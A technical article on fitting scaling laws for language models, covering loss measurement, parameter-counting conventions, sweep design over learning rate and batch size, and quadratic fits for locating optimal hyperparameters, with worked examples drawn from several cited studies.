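# Fitting neural scaling laws to sweeps over learning rate, batch size, data and model size

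## The quantities in a scaling law and how they are measured

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size and the amount of training it receives. Researchers obtain one by training many small networks and fitting a curve to the results. They use the curve to estimate how well a much larger network will perform before training it. Scaling laws have mattered most for large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. A developer usually gets one attempt at the final training run and has to choose its size, data and settings in advance.

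The best-known scaling laws have two inputs, model size and the amount of training text. Learning rate and batch size also change the result, sometimes by a lot. More recent work fits formulas to sweeps (sets of runs that differ in chosen settings) over all four.

### What goes into a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. The model has N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, the model reads a batch of B tokens, and the training program computes the gradient, which it uses to move each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. The learning rate, η, sets how far the parameters move. After K steps, the model has read D = B × K tokens.

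In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) mostly used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, so B was 524,288 tokens. They trained for 250,000 steps, which makes D about 131 billion tokens. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps, called warmup, and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. When a formula uses a single η for a whole run, η is the peak learning rate.

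A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and so allows a higher learning rate, but at fixed D, doubling the batch size B halves the number of steps K. Compute does not depend on batch size or learning rate. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND.

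### Loss, and which loss

A scaling law predicts the model's loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2.5 means that the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 8%.

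Training loss is this average over the batches the model is learning from. Held-out loss, which papers call validation loss or test loss, is the same average over text kept out of training. The two can diverge when a model sees the same text repeatedly and begins to memorise it, but they should agree when every token is new. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) therefore fits its laws to smoothed training loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption where both losses were available and found that they matched to roughly the sampling error of the held-out loss. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024) recommends plotting both curves and, if they do not separate, treating the data as effectively unlimited for a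 model of that size.

Most recent fits still use held-out loss, and there are good reasons to do so in a sweep. Training data can repeat by accident. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, two software faults repeated the text in the settings sweep up to ten times, though they think this did little harm because the models were too small to memorise much. Training loss also needs smoothing because it is averaged over only the latest batch, so its noise depends on the batch size, which the sweep varies. Evaluating every run on the same held-out text removes that difference.

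Even so, the measurement is not exact. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, used a held-out set of 204,800 sequences, about 0.84 billion tokens, and still list three sources of noise: the order of the training data, the random starting values of the parameters and the finite size of the held-out set. Porian and colleagues estimated the noise using 160 million held-out tokens. The finite sample alone produced a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002 nats. Small runs repeated with seven random seeds showed a larger spread at high loss, and they used a working estimate of the noise that falls from 0.05 nats for very poor models to 0.002 for those with a loss below 3. This noise is small, but the differences between neighbouring runs near the best learning rate are small too.

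A loss value also depends on the text used to measure it. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages the held-out loss over eleven domains with equal weight, so a loss of 2.9 there is not equivalent to a loss of 2.9 on web pages. Tokenization matters too, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Exponents transfer between studies better than constants do, though not perfectly.

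### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Nearly every scaling law is based on the power law, y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal interval multiplies the quantity by ten, and the slope of the line is the exponent b.

Loss complicates this because it cannot fall to zero. No reader can fully predict what comes next in a text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore defines the basic law as a floor plus a power law, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C can stand for model size, data or compute. Only the excess above the floor forms a straight line on log-log axes. Subtracting the floor relies on an uncertain estimate, since the floor cannot be observed and is fitted together with the exponent. The text treats the law as a local empirical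 model whose slope may differ from one regime to another.

### From the 2020 law to the 2022 law

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. For models trained to convergence on ample data, they found

L = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13,

where N leaves out the parameters in the embeddings (of which more below). Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters, which gives an idea of how shallow these slopes are. They fitted a similar law in dataset size, with an exponent of 0.095, and one in compute, with an exponent of 0.050. None of the three has a floor. The paper reports no departure from the straight line at the upper end but concedes that the curve must flatten eventually.

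The advice that followed was to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found instead that model and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as their earlier Gopher, which was four times the size and was trained on a quarter of the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of evaluations.

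One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the loss itself, the additive form:

L = E + a_N·N^(−α) + a_D·D^(−β).

E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the randomness of natural text. The second term is the extra loss that a model with only N parameters would have over an ideal predictor even after perfect training, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The form has known weaknesses far from the balanced runs, but most later work starts from it.

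Learning rate and batch size appear in neither law. Kaplan and colleagues tried several learning rates and schedules, reported that the schedule made little difference at convergence, and handled batch size with a separate correction. Hoffmann and colleagues set both by rules of thumb from earlier work. Su and colleagues argue that both can be left out because, within a reasonable range and with enough steps and data, they change how fast a model converges but not the loss it converges to. This argument is sound for converged models, but real runs stop well short of convergence, where the speed of convergence affects the loss. Both formulas therefore describe the loss of well-tuned runs. If somebody trains a model at three times the right learning rate, its loss enters the fit as though it were the best that N and D allow, which distorts the fitted coefficients.

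### One prediction worked by hand

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the additive form to data points they recovered from a figure in the 2022 paper, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the parameter term is 482.01 / (10^9)^0.3478 ≈ 482.01 / 1,350 ≈ 0.357. The data term is 2085.43 / (2 × 10^10)^0.3658 ≈ 2085.43 / 5,863 ≈ 0.356. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats.

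Doubling the parameters in the example run multiplies their term by 0.79 and lowers the loss to 2.454. Doubling the tokens instead lowers it to 2.450. Both changes use the same compute, since compute is 6ND, so the similar losses mean that the run is already close to the best balance of model size and data.

The coefficients first obtained by Hoffmann and colleagues (E = 1.6934, a_N = 406.4, α = 0.3392, a_D = 410.7, β = 0.2849) also give a loss of 2.53 for this run, but with a lower floor and a data term of 0.48 instead of 0.36. For Chinchilla, which lies well outside the range of the fitted runs, the refit gives 1.97 and the original 1.92. Two sets of coefficients can therefore agree within the range of the fitted runs and still disagree about the floor. The individual terms of the refit are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 on a_D, which they estimate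 at 2,085.

### What counts as a parameter

The studies above count N in different ways, and this causes part of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

A model's embedding is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. An output layer of the same size turns the model's internal state back into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models use one table for both, which is called tying. The embedding takes almost no compute because the model only looks up entries in it, whereas the output layer multiplies a full matrix at every position. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, takes more compute as the context gets longer, without any additional parameters.

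Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count N because, when they counted the embedding, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N. Without it, models of very different depth fell onto a single curve, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme shapes. Porian and colleagues suspect that, because the output layer shared its weights with the embedding, Kaplan and colleagues also left it out of the compute estimate, where it should be counted.

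Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, lay out the options as three yes-or-no choices: attention's compute, the embedding and the output layer. As the two tables are equal in size, this makes six distinct counts. Conventions in use include these:

| Study | Embedding | Output layer | Attention's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, additive fit (as Porian and colleagues read it) | yes | yes | no |
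| Porian and colleagues, main analysis | no | yes | no |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | yes, one tied table | same table | no |
| Lourie and colleagues | no | yes | yes |

Wang and colleagues sidestep the choice by replacing N with F, the training compute per token, which is roughly 6N.

The choice matters because the tables' share of a model changes with its size. If the share were constant, a power law in one count would be a power law in the other with a different constant. A table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. In the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the count is 5.17 million with the output layer and 0.33 million without it. In their largest, it is 902 million with the output layer and 826 million without it. Attention adds a much more even amount, between 10% and 21% across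 that range, and including it in the analysis barely changed their results.

Porian and colleagues first reproduced the 2020 set-up, including its count, which left out the output layer. They then measured the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, where N* is the best model size and C is compute, and got 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. Counting the output layer lowered both to about 0.70. Fixing an overlong warmup lowered them to 0.60, and tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other optimizer setting lowered them to 0.52 and 0.50, the latter matching the 2022 law. Counting therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap, and training choices account for the rest.

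In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters are counted. They trained five tiny models and fitted the same runs twice, getting an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without the embedding. They also showed that the additive law predicts this difference. When the law is rewritten in non-embedding parameters and sampled over the range of model sizes used in 2020, its local exponent is 0.74 to 0.78, compared with the 0.73 published that year. They recommend counting all parameters. But their experiment is an extreme case, because the models had only 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. By their formula, the embedding has more parameters than the rest of the model until the rest reaches about ten million.

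In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted scaling laws to the runs of Porian and colleagues, using several conventions for counting parameters and compute. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N produced substantially different laws, and the differences widened at large scales. Leaving them out of the compute count alone had very little effect. Fifteen of the surveyed papers do not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

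Lourie and colleagues, however, tried all six counts and obtained a reasonable law from each. They fitted models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked predictions on models of up to 268 million, which is the range where the counts should differ most. They found that the quality of the law depended on tuning. With 4 or 16 configurations per scale they could see no law, with 64 they got an imprecise one, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one.

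Poor tuning in the earlier runs does not fully explain why the way parameters are counted seemed to matter. Pearce and Song chose the best of four learning rates for every model and still saw the exponent for the best model size change from 0.49 to 0.74, and the runs that Li and colleagues refitted used predicted best settings for each size. A likelier explanation is that the studies looked at different outputs. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts the loss of somewhat larger models, and a flexible formula can absorb a change in N by shifting its coefficients. The exponent for the best model size describes N itself, so a different N gives a different exponent. If that is right, someone who only wants to predict the loss need not worry about the convention, provided the fit and the prediction use the same one. The convention does matter for dividing a compute budget between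 model and data based on runs below about 100 million parameters, and there the output layer belongs in the count because it uses part of that budget.

### The loss of any run, or the best settings for a planned one

The additive law predicts loss and also gives the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens. For a given C, loss is lowest when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. The run worked above used 1.2 × 10^20 operations, and for that budget the refit puts the optimum at 0.94 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens. Another approach is to find the best model size at each of several budgets and fit a power law to those sizes, without fitting the loss. Li and colleagues call the first approach performance prediction and the second ratio optimization.

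The same choice arises with learning rate and batch size. Ajroldi and colleagues find the best pair at each N and D, then fit a power law to each of the two values. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, their formulas give a peak learning rate of about 0.0005 and a batch of about 109 sequences, or some 450,000 tokens. Such a formula is compact and gives planners what they usually need. However, it doesn't show how much worse the result is when a run misses the best values, and hardware often dictates a batch several times larger than the ideal.

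A formula for the loss of any run also gives the increase in loss from using a learning rate or batch size away from its best value. Wang and colleagues write it as L(F, D, η, B) = L*(F, D) + ΔL(F, D, η, B), where L* is the lowest achievable loss at that model size and quantity of data, and ΔL, which is never negative, is the increase. Every run in the sweep, including the bad ones, then contributes to the fit. However, there are more coefficients to estimate from noisy losses, which makes it harder for the regression to converge. Li and colleagues advise that fitting the optimum directly is often better when nobody needs the loss itself.

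## Planning the training runs

Each loss used in a fit should be close to the best that its model size N and token count D allow. A sweep therefore has two layers. The outer layer varies N and D, and the inner layer varies learning rate and batch size at each pair to find the best loss. With six model sizes, nine token counts and fifteen combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sweep needs 810 results.

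### Laying out a sweep

Researchers usually space model sizes by a roughly constant factor, which spreads them about evenly on a logarithmic axis, and call the series a model ladder. The actual sizes rarely match the targets exactly, because a model's width has to be divisible by its number of attention heads and suit the hardware. Lourie and colleagues aimed for 4.2 million parameters in their smallest model and got 3.47 million.

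One common way to choose token budgets is to train every model size on every budget. This produces some lopsided runs, such as a tiny model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, which show how the benefit of data depends on model size. Another is to fix the training compute C and vary the model size, so that larger models get fewer tokens. At each C, the loss falls and then rises as the model grows, and the best size is where the loss is lowest. With either design, the chosen sizes and budgets may span too narrow a range of tokens per parameter to include the true optimum, as the *(Mis)Fitting* survey by Li and colleagues warns.

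The inner layer can use either a grid or random search. A grid tries every combination of a few learning rates and a few batch sizes, which makes it easy to read off the best learning rate at a given batch size. Random search draws each setting independently from a range. It works better when there are many settings, because a grid of three values for each of seven settings needs 2,187 runs. It also tests more values of each setting. With 25 runs, random search tests 25 learning rates, while a five-by-five grid tests five.

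### Four designs and their costs

The largest sweep produced Step Law, a formula for the best learning rate and batch size. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models, using nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and about 100 trillion tokens. That averages about 270 GPU-hours and 27 billion tokens per model. Their main grid covers 18 pairs of model size N and data size D. For each pair, it crosses eight learning rates, from about 0.0007 to 0.008, with eight batch sizes, from 32,768 to 4.2 million tokens. Many of the remaining runs tested whether the formula still holds with a different model shape, different training text, or a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of its parameters for each token.

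OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, covers a wider range with fewer points at each pair of model size N and data budget D. Ajroldi and colleagues trained six model sizes, from 47.6 million to 1.71 billion parameters, on nine budgets from 6 to 300 billion tokens, and kept the largest model out of the fits as a test. For each pair, they ran at least 15 of the 35 combinations of five learning rates and seven batch sizes, using larger batches for larger budgets.

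ArchSpace, a public platform for comparing model architectures, arranges its runs by compute. Wang and colleagues use five budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and try several model sizes at each. The largest budget accounts for 69% of the 1.44 × 10^20 total, so the smaller ones add relatively little compute. For a new architecture, the smallest search trains one model per budget and copies its size, token count, learning rate and batch size from the baseline architecture. The next option tries four to six sizes per budget with copied learning rates and batch sizes, which takes about five times as much compute. The full search adds a grid of, say, four learning rates by four batch sizes at every size, and takes about 80 times as much compute as the smallest. Copying makes sense only if the new architecture resembles the baseline, since otherwise its best settings may differ, making the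 comparison unfair to it.

| Design | Model sizes | Token budgets | Search at each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law, Li and colleagues | 215 million to 1.07 billion | 4 to 100 billion | grid, 8 learning rates × 8 batch sizes |
| OpenEuroLLM, Ajroldi and colleagues | 47.6 million to 1.71 billion | 6 to 300 billion | at least 15 points of a 5 × 7 grid |
| ArchSpace, Wang and colleagues | several at each of five compute budgets | compute divided by F | grid, for example 4 × 4 |
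| Lourie and colleagues | 4 to 268 million | eight, up to 32 tokens per parameter before decay | 64 to 934 random draws of seven settings |

The 18 Step Law pairs of model size and data size range from 19 to 465 tokens per parameter, while the longest ArchSpace runs for models of about one billion parameters reach only 10 to 14. A formula fitted to one of these ranges has little evidence to support its predictions in the other.

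All four are large for the field. The papers in the *(Mis)Fitting* survey that reported the number of data points per fit used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than two billion parameters.

### How many runs each scale needs

Lourie and colleagues tested directly how much the inner search matters. They drew configurations at random, varying the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.1, the batch size from 64 to 4,096 sequences, and five other settings, including warmup length and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). To simulate smaller searches, they fitted the additive form to their four smallest sizes using 4, 16, 64 or 256 configurations per size, then compared each fit with the best losses from the whole sweep.

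Only the fit with 256 configurations per scale was accurate. With 16, poorly tuned runs added too much noise for a reliable fit, and with 64 the scaling law was clear but extrapolated poorly.

Small models take less compute to train than large ones but are harder to tune, mostly because fewer of their configurations come close to the best loss. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. That is a generous margin, roughly 0.3 nats per token if a token has four or five characters. The chance that none of four random runs gets that close is 72%. For 16 runs it is 27%, and for 64 runs about 0.5%. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of configurations were within the margin, so four runs at that size are about as likely to include a good one as 16 runs at 4 million.

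The figure of 256 applies to this kind of search and is not a general requirement. Lourie and colleagues searched learning rates spanning four powers of ten and also varied five settings that other studies fix in advance. The OpenEuroLLM learning rates span a factor of 16, so only about 19 of 64 random draws from the wider range would fall within them. The OpenEuroLLM models are also larger. A grid of 15 or 16 points can therefore be enough for someone who already knows roughly where the optimum lies, but that knowledge may be missing for a new architecture or optimizer.

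The extra runs use less compute than one might expect. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Together, 256 runs at each of the four fitted sizes would use about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

### The noisy quadratic model

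How fast a search closes in on the best loss depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. In earlier work, Lourie and two co-authors found that a simple model describes this region well. If x is the list of settings (on suitable scales, such as the logarithm of the learning rate) and x* is the best choice, then

L(x) ≈ L* + (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*) + noise,

where the matrix H holds the curvature in every direction and the noise comes from the random seed. The loss is a bowl with a slightly fuzzy surface.

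The bowl is almost flat in some directions. For example, if raising the learning rate and batch size together hardly changes the loss, only one direction matters in a search over both. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of directions with substantial curvature, which can be much smaller than the number of hyperparameters searched.

The bowl shape gives the rate of progress. Along one curved direction, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, so the settings within a gap g of the best loss form an interval whose length is proportional to √g. With γ such directions, they fill a volume proportional to g^(γ/2). A random run therefore lands within g of the best loss with probability

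P = (g / w)^(γ/2),

where w is the range of losses over the region in which the bowl shape holds. After R runs in that region, the best one typically lies where the expected number of runs inside the gap is one, so R · (g/w)^(γ/2) = 1. Solving for the gap gives

g = w · R^(−2/γ).

The exact average has an extra constant, Γ(1 + 2/γ), which is 2 for γ = 1, 1 for γ = 2 and about 0.90 for γ = 3. With γ = 2, 100 runs leave a gap of about w/100. Reaching the same gap takes about 14 runs with γ = 1 (from 2/R² = 1/100) and about 858 with γ = 3 (from 0.90 · R^(−2/3) = 1/100). Each further direction that matters therefore requires many times more runs to reach the same gap.

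Lourie and colleagues estimated γ at every size and budget and found that it falls towards one as models grow. The amount of data has less effect. Their procedure did not allow values below one, so an estimate of one has reached its lower limit.

These run counts are optimistic because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that all R runs fall inside the bowl-shaped region. At 4 million parameters, that region held only the best 7% or 8% of the runs, so getting 100 runs inside it would take about 1,300 runs. For the longest runs at 268 million parameters, it held half of them, so 200 runs would be enough.

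The second assumption is that there is no seed noise. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model of about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats at its best settings. It was up to three times larger at high learning rates or small batches. Once the expected gap is down to that size, further runs mostly find luckier seeds. The lowest loss from ten runs with equally good settings would be about 0.004 nats below their average, and a fit to that loss would include the difference as if it came from better tuning.

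### Which scale moves the forecast most

An error in the measured loss at one scale does not affect a forecast as much as the same error at another. Suppose that the floor is known, so that the logarithm of the excess loss is a straight line in the logarithm of scale. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimises the sum of squared errors. Its prediction at any point u* is a weighted sum of the measurements y₁, y₂ and so on, with weights

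h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²,

where n is the number of scales, u_j is the position of scale j on the logarithmic axis and ū is the average position. Statisticians call the weight h_j the leverage of measurement j.

For four equally spaced scales at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.5 and the sum of squares is 5. A forecast one step beyond the data sits at position 5, so h_j = 1/4 + 2.5 × (j − 2.5)/5 = (j − 2)/2. The weights are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. Extending the same calculation further out gives:

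| Forecast position | Smallest scale | Second | Third | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step beyond | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| two steps beyond | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| three steps beyond | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

An error in the measured loss at the largest scale shifts the one-step forecast by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest scale has no effect. An error at the smallest scale shifts the forecast by half as much in the opposite direction. Poor tuning always makes the measured loss too high, so a badly tuned smallest model makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too low. Small models are the hardest to tune, so a sparse hyperparameter search is likely to make scaling look better than it is.

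A real fit also has to estimate the irreducible loss, which makes it less stable than these weights suggest. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

### Dividing a compute budget

Combining the two results shows where to spend the compute. The forecast error is at most the sum over scales of |h_j| times the tuning gap there, and the total cost is the number of runs at each scale times the cost of one. Minimising the first for a fixed total of the second gives

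R_j = (2 |h_j| A_j / (γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j / (γ_j + 2)),

where c_j is the cost of one run, A_j is w times the constant above, and λ takes whatever value makes the total match the budget. Runs should go to scales with high leverage and a low cost per run, but with diminishing returns.

As an example, suppose that a run at each of the same four scales uses four times as much compute as a run at the scale below. Let γ be 2 at the two smaller scales and 1 at the two larger ones, and let w be the same at all four. With a budget equal to 20 runs at the largest scale, the formula gives about 140 runs at the smallest scale, 17 at the third and 13 at the largest. The remaining compute is enough for nine runs at the second scale, which has no leverage. The largest scale uses about two thirds of the compute.

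Simpler allocation rules do worse under the same assumptions. For the same budget, giving every scale 15 runs makes the bound on the forecast error about 2.6 times as large, mostly because the smallest model is poorly tuned. Giving every scale a quarter of the compute leaves only five runs at the largest scale and makes the bound about 3.2 times as large.

Lourie and colleagues derived this scheme but left testing it to future work. It requires values of γ and w before the sweep begins, though a planner can check them afterwards. The zero weight at the second scale is the least reliable part because it depends on the fit being a straight line. When the floor is unknown, the middle scales show how much the curve bends, so skipping them would be unwise. Spacing the scales widely also helps because it increases the sum of squares in the leverage formula. In a later comparison of two architectures,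 Lourie and colleagues used three sizes, of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and kept the largest for checking.

### One run for several token budgets

Sweeping over token budgets takes a lot of compute because the learning rate schedule normally depends on the length of the run. A cosine schedule reaches its lowest learning rate at the last step, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run can't replace a finished run of half the length. The Step Law sweep used cosine schedules, so every token budget needed its own runs.

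The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids most of this. After warmup, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. A researcher can therefore cover several budgets with one long run at the constant rate, saving checkpoints along the way and starting a short decay from each. Separate runs for the OpenEuroLLM budgets of 6, 12, 20, 30, 50, 80, 120, 200 and 300 billion tokens would take 818 billion tokens in total. If the last 20% of each budget is spent on decay, one shared run of 240 billion tokens and nine decays take about 404 billion, which matches the saving of roughly half that Ajroldi and colleagues estimate. They also put the decay runs at 78.6% of their total compute, but the decays make up only about 40% of the tokens in this calculation, so their figure may include other compute.

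Choosing the best settings from the constant-rate checkpoints would also save the compute spent on decays, but it works only if decay doesn't change which settings are best. In a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, which generate text by restoring corrupted tokens, von Rütte and colleagues argued that decay leaves the best learning rate and batch size largely unchanged and shifts the final loss by a constant factor. Ajroldi and colleagues found otherwise on their own models. Decay helped more at high learning rates and small batches, and the gain grew with model size and training length. The best learning rate after decay was up to four times the best rate before it.

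The shift may be larger than that factor. Before decay, the best learning rate was consistently 0.00025, the smallest in the grid, so the true optimum could be lower.

A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps the parameters bouncing around the minimum, which adds to the loss until the rate falls. Comparing runs before the decay therefore makes high learning rates look worse than they should, because their loss still includes noise that the decay would remove. When Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, runs with lower learning rates were ahead during the stable phase, but a run with a higher rate, 0.003, had the lowest loss at the end.

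The final learning rate also affects which peak rate works best. In the Step Law study, Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens with two schedules, one ending at a fixed 0.00001 and the other at a tenth of the peak. The best peak rate was lower with the second schedule, because a high peak left the final rate too high for the loss to settle. The best learning rate found in a sweep therefore depends on the schedule used.

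The evidence against the earlier claim is fairly strong for ordinary language models, but it does not show that von Rütte and colleagues were wrong about diffusion models. Including the decay also improves the loss formula's predictions. When Lourie and colleagues added it to a fit that already tuned settings for each pair of N and D, the squared error on held-out larger models fell by 98%. The tuning alone had cut it by 50%. They also dropped the two shortest token budgets from every fit, because the formula fitted short runs poorly.

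### Grid edges and reused learning rates

When the best run in a grid uses the highest or lowest value tested, the real optimum probably lies outside the grid. The measured loss is then too high by an unknown amount. If this happens at the largest scale, the whole error carries over into the forecast. A grid that works at one scale can fail at another. In the OpenEuroLLM fits, the best batch size grows roughly with the square root of the data, rising about sixfold between 6 and 300 billion tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues therefore increased their batch sizes with the budget and checked that the best combination after decay was never on the grid's boundary. Where the formula has separate terms for batch size and steps, a planner may need fewer batch sizes.

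Warmup can also ruin the runs in a grid that combine a large batch with a small token budget. The OpenEuroLLM runs all warm up for 2,000 steps. With the largest batch, 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, warmup takes 8.4 billion tokens, more than the smallest budget. Ajroldi and colleagues left out every combination in which warmup would exceed 30% of the run. Lourie and colleagues instead set warmup to a fraction of each run, at most an eighth.

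Using one learning rate at every scale causes errors that are harder to notice, because the losses can still form a smooth curve. The best rate falls as models grow. By the OpenEuroLLM formula, at constant tokens per parameter, it drops to a little over a third between 47.6 million and 983 million parameters. In the bowl model, excess loss grows as the square of the mismatch between the rate used and the best rate. If the reused rate is right for the smallest of four scales and the mismatch grows by equal steps on a logarithmic axis, the errors are 0, 1, 4 and 9 units. With the weights −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, the forecast one step beyond the largest scale is then 11 units too high. If the rate is right for the largest scale instead, the errors are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the forecast is 4 units too low. Reusing one rate can therefore make an architecture look worse or better than it is, depending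 on the scale at which the researcher tuned it.

Lourie and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated searches with a single model of all settings across scales, but they had no consistent success, so they went back to tuning each scale independently. In its full search, ArchSpace starts each grid from the learning rate and batch size that the baseline's formula predicts for that model size and budget, then selects settings by their measured losses.

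## Finding the best learning rate and batch size at one scale

Once the runs for one model size and token budget have finished, the simplest estimate of the best settings is the grid point with the lowest loss, which Li and colleagues used for Step Law. This is a reasonable way to pick settings for that one model, because loss changes slowly near the optimum and a near miss raises it only slightly. It works less well when the estimates are used to fit a formula that predicts the best settings for larger models, because the fit depends on where the optimum is, and that is hard to locate when the loss around it is so flat.

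If neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of two, as in the OpenEuroLLM sweep, the true optimum can be up to 41% away from the nearest tested value. Step Law used a finer spacing of √2, which cuts this to 19%. When grid points have nearly equal losses, noise decides which one looks best. In one Step Law experiment, Li and colleagues tuned eight models of different shapes, all with 429 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. The best learning rate was 0.00098, 0.00138 or 0.00195, and the best batch size was 131,072 or 262,144 tokens. They took this narrow range as evidence that shape hardly matters. But the learning rates span two grid steps, and the best grid points alone cannot show whether shape or noise caused the difference.

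### A parabola through the losses

The usual approach is to fit a smooth curve to all the losses and take its minimum. A quadratic is the natural choice under the noisy quadratic model. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found that the quadratic approximation holds in language model pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and image classification, but only near the optimum. Very bad runs can therefore distort the fit.

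Here is an invented example with one setting. Suppose that learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 give losses of 2.412, 2.400 and 2.406. Let x be the number of doublings from 0.001, so the three runs sit at x = −1, 0 and 1. The parabola through them is

L = 2.400 − 0.003x + 0.009x².

The coefficient of x² is the average of the two outer losses minus the middle one, and the coefficient of x is the last loss minus the first, divided by two. The minimum is at x = 0.003 / (2 × 0.009) = 1/6, which is a learning rate of about 0.00112. If the last loss were 2.402 instead, the coefficient of x² would be 0.007 and the coefficient of x would be −0.005, which would move the minimum to about 0.00128. The best grid point would still be 0.001, so it doesn't reflect the shift.

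Noise can also make the best grid point jump. Suppose the second set of losses is correct and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues found in a small model. The run at 0.002 would then have a lower measured loss than the run at 0.001 about three times in ten, which would double the estimated optimum. The parabola's minimum moves more gradually, but it is unreliable with only three points because the curve passes through all of them exactly and none of the noise averages out. The curvature of 0.007 would have a standard deviation of 0.0033.

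Smoothing improves the estimate of the best settings far more than the estimate of the lowest loss. In the first version of the example, the curve's lowest point is only 0.00025 below the best measured loss. Ajroldi and colleagues use the fitted surface to find the best settings, but they fit their scaling laws for the loss to the raw measurements so that smoothing errors don't affect those laws.

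### The surface in two settings

With both settings varying, the parabola becomes a bowl. At each pair of model size N and token budget D, Ajroldi and colleagues fit

L(η, B) = c₀ + c₁η + c₂η² + c₃B + c₄B² + c₅ηB

by ordinary least squares. They count the batch in sequences of 4,096 tokens, but using tokens would only rescale c₃, c₄ and c₅. The last term lets the best learning rate change with the batch size. Each pair has at least 15 runs, so at least nine more than the six coefficients need, which lets some of the noise average out.

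At the bottom of the bowl, the slope is zero in both directions:

c₁ + 2c₂η + c₅B = 0 and c₃ + 2c₄B + c₅η = 0.

Solving the two equations gives

η* = (c₃c₅ − 2c₁c₄) / (4c₂c₄ − c₅²) and B* = (c₁c₅ − 2c₂c₃) / (4c₂c₄ − c₅²).

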